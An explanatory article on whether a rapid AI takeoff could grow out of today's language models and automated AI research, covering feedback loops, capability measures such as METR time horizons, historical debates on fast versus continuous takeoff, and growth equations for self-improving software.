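# Whether AGI could arrive through a rapid takeoff built on existing AI systems

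## What a rapid takeoff is and how today's AI systems are built

A rapid takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence makes years of progress within months and reaches or surpasses human level at most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about whether one could grow out of the models, data centers and research methods that AI companies use today. The route they discuss most is the automation of AI research. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If each successor does more of that work, and does it better, each advance could speed up the next.

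Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some definitions are looser. For example, *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a news article in The Star, defines AGI as machines that can do most of what a skilled human can. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, so an AGI that was never used outside a laboratory would not qualify.

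Takeoff is the passage from AI near human level to AI far beyond it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, distinguishes the speed of takeoff, meaning how long the passage takes, from when it begins. If AI gets close to human level only in 2050 but surpasses every human expert by the following spring, the takeoff is late but fast. It would be early but slow if AI got close in 2028 and then needed twenty years for the rest. We can therefore infer little about speed from a forecast date for AGI. A fast takeoff could also follow a steep but predictable curve or come in jumps.

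People also mean different things by "fast". CeSIA reserves the word for a takeoff that takes days or even hours, as if the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two OpenAI models released almost three years apart, happened every day. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition, in which years of advances are compressed into months or less. The looser definition is more useful for existing systems because training a single large model can take about three months.

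### How a company makes a model

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a company gathers an enormous body of text and other data, has the network predict what comes next in it, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs for the most capable models can last three months or more.

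A pretrained model predicts text well but is not yet very useful for doing work. To make it useful, the company puts it through post-training, first on examples of good answers and then on problems with checkable solutions, such as a mathematics question or a program that must pass its tests. The model makes many attempts at these problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training usually takes much less time than pretraining, and a company can repeat it on the same pretrained model.

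During both stages, researchers also run experiments, testing new ideas on small models and extrapolating the results to full size, because a bad idea in a full-size run would waste months. The company then runs the finished model for customers and its own staff, which engineers call inference. Much inference is now used to run agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

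All of this takes computing power, or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training compute (making a model), experimental compute (testing ideas) and inference compute (running the finished product). These uses compete, because a chip that is serving customers is not testing a research idea.

Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In a rough example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that doubles its chips and triples its efficiency has six times as much.

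AI agents already work at every one of these stages. The most detailed description is in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one training incident, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and in about two hours it traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days. In post-training, models generate the attempts they learn from. In research, agents write and run experiments toward a goal that someone else has set, and Anthropic says they do this at least as well as skilled humans. On the serving side, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors in the company's customer interface a thousand times rarer.

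Other companies describe similar uses of AI. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI on using agents to train, evaluate and secure future models, and Google on using AI in technical design and to come up with research ideas. According to Anthropic, people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. These are companies' accounts of their own products, and striking incidents aren't typical of daily work, but the accounts do establish that AI is already used to build better AI.

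### Three loops, turning at different speeds

There is more than one such loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates them by what the AI improves:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and training methods. These yield a better AI, which goes back to work on software.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Models trained and run on those chips are more capable, and they design the next generation.
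- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. More chips allow more and better AI, which in turn designs better robots and builds more factories.

The loop's generation time is the time it takes to get from an AI system to the successor it helped build. For software, the main delay is training a new model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months. Fine-tuning and other post-training improvements take far less time. Getting a new chip design into factories and producing a stock of the chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. AI might shorten all these delays, but their current lengths differ greatly.

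The software loop is fastest because nothing in it needs manufacturing. A company can put an improved model to work on the chips it already owns almost as soon as training ends. This loop is also the most likely to be the first to run without people, because the work is digital, much of it has a clear measure of success, and AI companies have complete records of how their own staff do it. By contrast, Forethought notes that chip designers' knowledge often passes from master to apprentice inside other firms.

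The software loop therefore matters most for a takeoff from existing systems, since it could in principle run in existing data centers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached the level of expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models, one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands. The slower loops could still matter if software alone proved too weak, because more and better chips would add to the software loop's effect. That kind of takeoff would probably start more gradually.

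### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

We learn very little about a loop's strength from the fact that it exists. Part of the confusion is over wording. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers conflate several claims that need separate evidence.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI helping to make better AI, however much of the work humans still do. This is already happening. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which has not happened. The broader kind does not guarantee full automation. For example, better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, but chip companies still employ engineers.

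*Full automation of AI research* means that AI does all of it. This does not guarantee *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labor. Suppose also that good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software quality takes four times as much research as the one before. Then each doubling takes twice as long as the last, for example six months, then a year, then two years. Progress would speed up sharply when the automation arrived and slow down afterwards. I. J. Good did not address this possibility in his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion. Whether progress slows in this way depends on the returns to research effort, written r, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

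An *intelligence explosion* is an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. If it happens through better software on a fixed stock of chips, it is a *software intelligence explosion*. Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't always lead to an intelligence explosion. If the first doubling of capability took a year and each later one took 5% less time than the last, the first five would take four and a half years, and the sixth would still take more than nine months. The acceleration may also end early if data, compute or some task that only humans can do becomes a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations have this property, known as a finite-time singularity, but nobody expects a real system to have it.

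The four ideas also don't have to happen in order. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected to one of Anthropic's risk reports partly because the report's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up before full automation. An explosion could also depend on a growing supply of chips, in which case it would never be strictly self-sustaining.

An intelligence explosion would also not necessarily produce AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The loop depends on the skills used in AI research, which could improve quickly while an AI's ability to manage a hospital, for example, improved much more slowly.

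### Two ways to measure capability

Any claim that AI progress is speeding up requires a measure of progress. Single tests work poorly because models soon score near the top of them. Much of the public evidence uses one of two measures that avoid this problem.

The first is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a financial testing program run thirty times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, had AI agents attempt each one about eight times, and fitted a curve for each agent:

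probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The agent therefore succeeds half the time when t equals h, its time horizon. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 METR had put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the most that METR's tasks could then measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

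A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The measure's more serious weakness is its choice of tasks, which are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. The subject matters even more. In a note on the measure's limits, one of its inventors at METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through screens, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A very long horizon on METR's tasks would therefore be strong evidence about coding but much weaker evidence about AGI.

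The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers more ground. It comes from the research group Epoch AI and merges many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which uses the same S-shaped function:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The method doesn't use data on how long tasks take humans. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale, provided that other models' scores link their tests. The published index fixes its units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at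 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount hotter. A rise from 130 to 140 on the index need not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. The index can therefore rank models well and still be misleading about whether progress is accelerating, which is what anyone watching for a takeoff wants to know. The time horizon, though measured in hours, has a version of the same problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

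### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so all the evidence about one is indirect. Arguments can show that a route to takeoff is coherent, and historical analogies can show whether past technologies advanced in jumps. Growth models turn the arguments into conditions that researchers could check. Researchers estimate the values in these models from past data, but those data come from a period when humans did nearly all the research. Simulations combine the models and estimates, and can show which assumptions most affect the speed of takeoff, but errors in those assumptions carry over into the results.

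Experiments directly test what agents can do in AI research, but only on problems small enough to grade. Company reports come closer to the real process, but outsiders can rarely check them in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Public measures such as the ECI could reveal an acceleration that had already begun. Figures on chips, electricity and money indicate limits on how quickly the physical inputs can grow. Forecasts record what informed people expect after weighing this evidence, but none has a track record on an event of this kind.

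## One breakthrough or growth out of deployed systems

The argument for an intelligence explosion is much older than any AI system that could start one. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
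2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including a successor better than itself.
4. The successor could do the same, and so on, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are fairly safe. A machine that is a better designer than the people who designed it should be able to improve on their work, unless they had already found the best possible design. The fourth step is weaker. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left the repetition implicit, and repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successor scores 150. If each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never reach 200.

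Good's argument therefore also needs the premise that design does not get harder faster than the designers get better. He did not defend this premise, and people still disagree about it. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that it holds for AI, and estimates that today's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Settling the question requires data on how much research each past improvement took.

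Good also started from a machine already far more intelligent than people, so his argument does not cover how such a machine would first appear. It might come from a single breakthrough that turns weak AI into very powerful AI almost at once, or grow out of systems people already use.

### The case for a sudden jump

In the December 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. People have greatly improved their tools, but they still think with much the same brains as their ancestors ten thousand years ago. Such a program could improve its own reasoning, and each improvement could help it find the next. Yudkowsky added that, besides access to its code, the program would need to be able to identify which changes would help. He therefore expected a "discontinuity at the point where the AI understands how to do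 AI theory".

One reader objected that an AI's working code would probably be small and already efficient, and that the mind would form through learning. Language models largely fit this description. The code that trains one is tiny compared with the billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody knows how to make a model much more intelligent by editing those numbers by hand. Because training a successor takes months, a takeoff within hours is much less plausible than it seemed in 2008, but the same isn't true of a takeoff within a year.

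The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. The rate of progress is the first divided by the second, so if effort triples while recalcitrance doubles, progress becomes one and a half times as fast. A takeoff can therefore be fast because effort rises sharply, as it would if AI took over the research, or because recalcitrance drops, as it would if someone found a much better method. The ratio is useful for sorting arguments, but it can't produce a forecast because neither quantity has a unit. According to AI Impacts, a research group, Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as lasting months or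 years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. Most of the rapid takeoffs that researchers now discuss would be moderate on this scale.

Unused computing power could also cause a jump. Suppose a new method reached human level with a thousandth of the compute that existing methods need. Its inventors could run it on an enormous scale as soon as it worked, using data centers already built for the old methods. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects that by then the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AIs at human level and human speed.

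This argument assumes that the new method is efficient from the start. If the first working version were inefficient, a company would need a huge cluster just to run it, leaving little spare capacity. The date also matters because the stock of chips keeps growing. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late, and a smaller surplus of chips is one reason to think so.

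### The case for continuity

Yudkowsky's main opponent in 2008 was the economist Robin Hanson. According to Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias late that year, and again in person in June 2011. Hanson thought it unlikely that one project would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He argued that past growth had come from many modest innovations spread across the economy. A team that made one advance would still depend on advances made by others, and its rivals could copy its work. Hanson also expected intelligence to need a large stock of knowledge rather than one clever design. The collected debate by Yudkowsky and Hanson includes Hanson's post "I Heart Cyc", about a long-running project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand.

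Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw language models well. A single general learning method now handles translation, programming and mathematics, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to a hand-built store of facts. But the method works only because it learns from an enormous body of human writing, and it needs huge investments in chips. Several companies also have similar models at the same time. This fits Hanson's picture of dependence and imitation better than the idea of a lone program improving itself.

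Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a more general reason to expect continuity in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be powerful enough to transform the world, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that AI had already changed a great deal.

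Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that world output now takes about 25 years to double, which means growth of roughly 3% a year.

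The disagreement depends on whether a slightly worse AI is only slightly less useful. Often it is, as a slightly worse translator is still worth having. But an aircraft that can fly only nine tenths of the way across an ocean is useless for crossing it. If research needs some ability that AI lacks, AI could improve for years with little effect on the pace of research, and then have a large effect soon after it gained that ability.

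### How a continuous takeoff can be fast

A takeoff can be continuous and still be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how this could happen. Early systems such as Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, speed up AI research slightly. Better ones speed it up more, and systems near human level do most of the research. AI passes through every stage, but the later stages take much less time than the earlier ones.

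*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple calculation. Suppose AI can do anything people do, so total output is just human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Hold human output at 100 for simplicity:

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

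Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and slight growth in human output would take it past double. It then doubles again in the fifth year alone. By Christiano's test this takeoff is slow, even though AI output grows from about 1% to 300% of human output in five years.

If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, total output would first double within a year once it reached about 112, with no four-year doubling before that. That takeoff would be fast, but its curve would be just as smooth. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff in this model is a tripling of AI output each year. Outsiders might still see jumps, because they see a company's progress only when it releases a model. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap in ability between one release and the next.

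Christiano's test also measures economic growth rather than AI progress. Hospitals, factories and governments take time to adopt new tools, so a company could develop very powerful AI within 18 months while world output barely changed. The takeoff would then count as fast even if every model had been only a little better than the last.

### How often past technologies jumped

Past technologies offer a rough check on how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for inventions that might have caused abrupt progress. For each invention, it chose measures such as the height of the tallest building, collected historical data, and calculated how many years ahead of the past trend each new record came. For example, if a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, reaching 800 five years later would be a hundred years of progress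 in five, or a jump of 95 years.

The researchers counted a jump as substantial if it equaled at least ten years of earlier progress and as large if it equaled at least a hundred. They called it robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. They found 88 substantial jumps across 38 trends, 39 of them large, from 63 separate events, though many of the jumps came from patchy data. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, among them the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump.

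That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a separate list of 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. It guesses that a third of these, or about 4 in 50, would prove large and robust on closer study, and says even this is probably too high. Large jumps are therefore unusual, but not so rare that history rules one out for AI.

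The causes of the jumps may be more useful to know than their frequency. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aircraft improved steadily after 1903 but could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic until 1919. By then they were about four times faster than the fastest liners, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped even though the underlying progress was gradual. Ballistic missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks anyone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted. A jump of this kind in AI might also be partly predictable from steady progress on the abilities that research requires.

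Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, after a new class of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace describes the link between jumps and faster progress as a quick observation that needs checking.

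The study included only two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current wave of AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. This is weak evidence against a rapid takeoff, however, because a rapid takeoff could fall below the study's ten-year minimum. If AI made five years of progress in six months, the jump would be only four and a half years.

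### Two current views

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes one of the most detailed recent cases for a sudden takeoff, though he doesn't expect it to come from language models. He argues that the human brain uses a fairly simple learning method that AI researchers have not yet discovered. In his view, the method's design must be compact because it fits in the human genome, and very general because the same kind of brain that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

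Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI using this method would need about one consumer graphics chip, even for training. Once such an AI did anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, by which Byrnes means AI that far outperforms people in essentially every domain. This work would take zero to two years.

Byrnes expects so little extra work because a brain-like AI would learn differently from a language model. Language models learn by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits how far they can go. A brain-like AI would have to work things out from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Anything that stopped it from reaching superintelligence would probably have stopped it before it became impressive. In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects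 resistance to be low. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think that resistance will be high and rising, but that research effort will rise even faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom and Doom 1* with a version of Christiano's argument. He argued that the first brain-like AI would probably be inefficient, so a company would run it on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. The company could also smooth the transition by combining it with language models. He added that AI took years to pass through the human range at chess and Go. From data on AlphaZero, he estimated that going from the level of a skilled Go player to far beyond the best one took 30 to 300 times more compute. Byrnes answered that imitation would hold a brain-like AI back, and that a worse version could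 precede the full one by only a few person-years of research. Nobody can test that answer yet because nobody has built such a system.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect almost the opposite. They argue that intelligence has always grown through social organization. Primate intelligence increased with group size. Language let people build on knowledge they had not discovered themselves, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. The next explosion would likewise come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions.

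They also cite their own experiments on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system. On hard problems, these models produce something like a debate between several points of view. The researchers found that encouraging this debate accounted for the models' better accuracy. This supports the claim that intelligence can be social, but it weakens the case that people must take part. If one model can hold the debate alone, a company could run millions of such models in its own data centers with few people involved. A takeoff could then be social in the researchers' sense and still happen quickly inside one company.

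### How language models developed from 2020 to 2026

So far, language models fit Christiano's argument about worse versions well. In 2020 GPT-3 could write fluent text but could do little work on its own. Later models became useful assistants, then unreliable agents, then agents that could complete long programming tasks. Companies sold most of these versions and spent the money on bigger ones. They left little computing power unused for a breakthrough to exploit.

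Economic growth fits Christiano's view less well. He expected AI that was merely very powerful to speed up growth before anyone built something much stronger. AI now writes much of the leading companies' code, but world output is growing nowhere near 19% a year. If AI research sped up sharply from here, the technology could easily advance continuously and the takeoff still be fast by Christiano's test.

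This history weakens one of Byrnes's premises, though it can't refute him directly because his method is not a language model. Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it took years of research to get from that core to current systems, so a simple core doesn't guarantee that capable systems will follow quickly. Byrnes replied in a July 2026 addition to the essay that the long series of improvements came from language models' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like AI would not share.

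Progress in language models has also challenged his view of their limits. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, he said he no longer uses the word "plateau" for them and would have been surprised by how capable they have become. He still expected them to struggle with problems unlike anything in their training data. In his 2025 essay, he had predicted that language models would help the search for a brain-like method only in the way other research tools do. But they could contribute much more to that search if they become capable of original research.

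A real change of method has already happened once in this period. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on problems with checkable answers, which many users noticed as a shift in ability in early 2025. Companies added this training to their existing language models, which is how Greenblatt expects a new method to arrive.

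The same episode counts partly against Evans and colleagues, because the largest gains came from training individual models better, while organizing people and agents into institutions contributed much less. Salvaggio adds that today's agents are mostly copies with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas, whereas human groups benefit from members who think differently. A billion such agents could do a great deal of work on a research problem but would bring far fewer than a billion independent points of view.

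## The growth equation behind self-improving AI

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that designers improve at least as fast as design gets harder. Several recent models make this assumption precise with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why economic growth had not sped up even though the number of researchers had grown enormously. Jones's explanation, as *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* summarizes it, was that each advance makes further advances harder, so an economy needs more and more researchers just to keep growing. A rival family of models explains the same puzzle differently and allows technology to keep growing exponentially even if the population stays constant.

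### Jones's equation

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant representing each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in one another's way, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. Two teams may make the same discovery, and large groups spend more of their time on coordination. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

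The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see if we divide both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, a fixed number of researchers achieve half the growth rate once technology is twice as advanced. Their progress never stops, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

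To keep growth steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort then produces λ/β doublings of technology. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that during steady growth r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it without measuring λ and β separately. For example, if software efficiency has been doubling every year and research effort every two years, r is 2. The estimates for AI come from historical data on these two rates.

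### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Once AI does all the research, L is a number of AIs rather than people, and better software increases it. The simplest case is software that makes AI cheaper to run. If a company halves the compute that each copy needs, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. With the company's compute fixed at C:

L = C × A

Chan and colleagues also consider software that makes training more efficient, which gives a company more capable AIs rather than more of them. They assume that these gains increase the effective number of researchers proportionally, but concede that this is questionable. The assumption might understate the effect, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Ord points out that if A measures only efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, not in intelligence.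 He treats this as a rough lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

The estimate that one company could run millions of AI researchers comes from dividing two counts of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Chan and colleagues put the output of OpenAI's chips at about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Even at today's pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

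If we replace L with C × A in Jones's equation and collect the powers of A, we get:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right except A is now constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Since r is λ/β, this is the same as saying that r is above 1. There are three possibilities:

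- If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The earlier example of doublings that take six months, then a year, then two years has λ = 1 and β = 2, so r is one half.
- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and software improves at a steady exponential rate. Economists call this a knife-edge, because the slightest change in r would end it.
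- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

Confusingly, Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, λ/β is 2 while Ord's r is 1.3.

The value of r need not stay the same throughout a takeoff. Chan and colleagues note that it must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever on a finite set of chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration could stop much earlier, which would make it only a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two steps, each using half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one. If AI cuts the compute for that step by a factor of a thousand, the total still falls only by about half, and further work on that step reduces it very little. The spurt then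 ends unless AI starts to improve the other step too.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. These values give an r of about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements now double training efficiency.

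For progress to become ten times faster, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the time they take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the software is about 500 times better than at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The outcome is very different if the two exponents swap places, so that λ is 1.01 and β is 1.40. Then r is 0.72, and each doubling takes 31% longer than the one before. The table gives the total number of months needed in each case, along with the case in which r is exactly 1:

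| Doublings completed | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 22.5 | 41.5 |
| 7 | 16.1 | 31.5 | 81.7 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 150.7 |

If r is 0.72, nine doublings take twelve and a half years, and progress at the end is less than a tenth as fast as at the start. The three cases look fairly similar for the first year, so it would be hard to tell early on which one we were in. The data don't rule out the slow case either, because two of the three estimates that Chan and colleagues averaged have 90% intervals that include values of r below 1.

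We also can't work out the speed of the acceleration from r alone. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. A λ of 1.40 is odd in Jones's terms, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. That is the opposite of stepping on toes, and Ord's statement of the equation limits λ to 1 or less.

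The length of the first doubling also matters, because halving it would halve every later time. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, although their example assumes AI has already taken over all the research. If millions of AI researchers had just joined the work, the first doubling could be much shorter than 4.5 months. A shortage of compute for experiments could make it longer.

### Feedback loops turn in steps

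If we continue the r = 1.39 column, the results soon become absurd. The twentieth doubling takes less than a day, and infinitely many doublings are complete by month 19. This is a finite-time singularity, and the equation produces one for every r above 1.

Ord traces the problem to treating improvement as continuous, as if an AI benefited from a better algorithm the moment it found one. In reality, the company must first build the improvement into a successor, which then starts work. Ord compares this to a microphone left too close to a loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps because it needs time to travel back to the microphone. Those steps are too short to hear, but each step in AI development could last months.

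Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive turns of the loop. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The improvements to A add up without limit.

If the generation times add up without limit, only a finite number of turns can finish before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many turns there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and the improvements add up without limit, infinitely many turns fit in before some date, and A passes every finite level by then.

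Ord illustrates the theorem with one loop that narrowly fails the first condition and one that narrowly meets it. In the first loop, the nth turn takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If the unit is a year and A starts at 1, then A goes to 2, to 8, to 2,048 and then to a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the loop never reaches infinity. In the second loop, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to A. The improvements still add up without limit, but the times add up to only about 100 years, so even this very weak loop reaches infinity by then.

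A takeoff could therefore be rapid even without a singularity. Ord's first loop is a much stronger reason to worry about one than his second.

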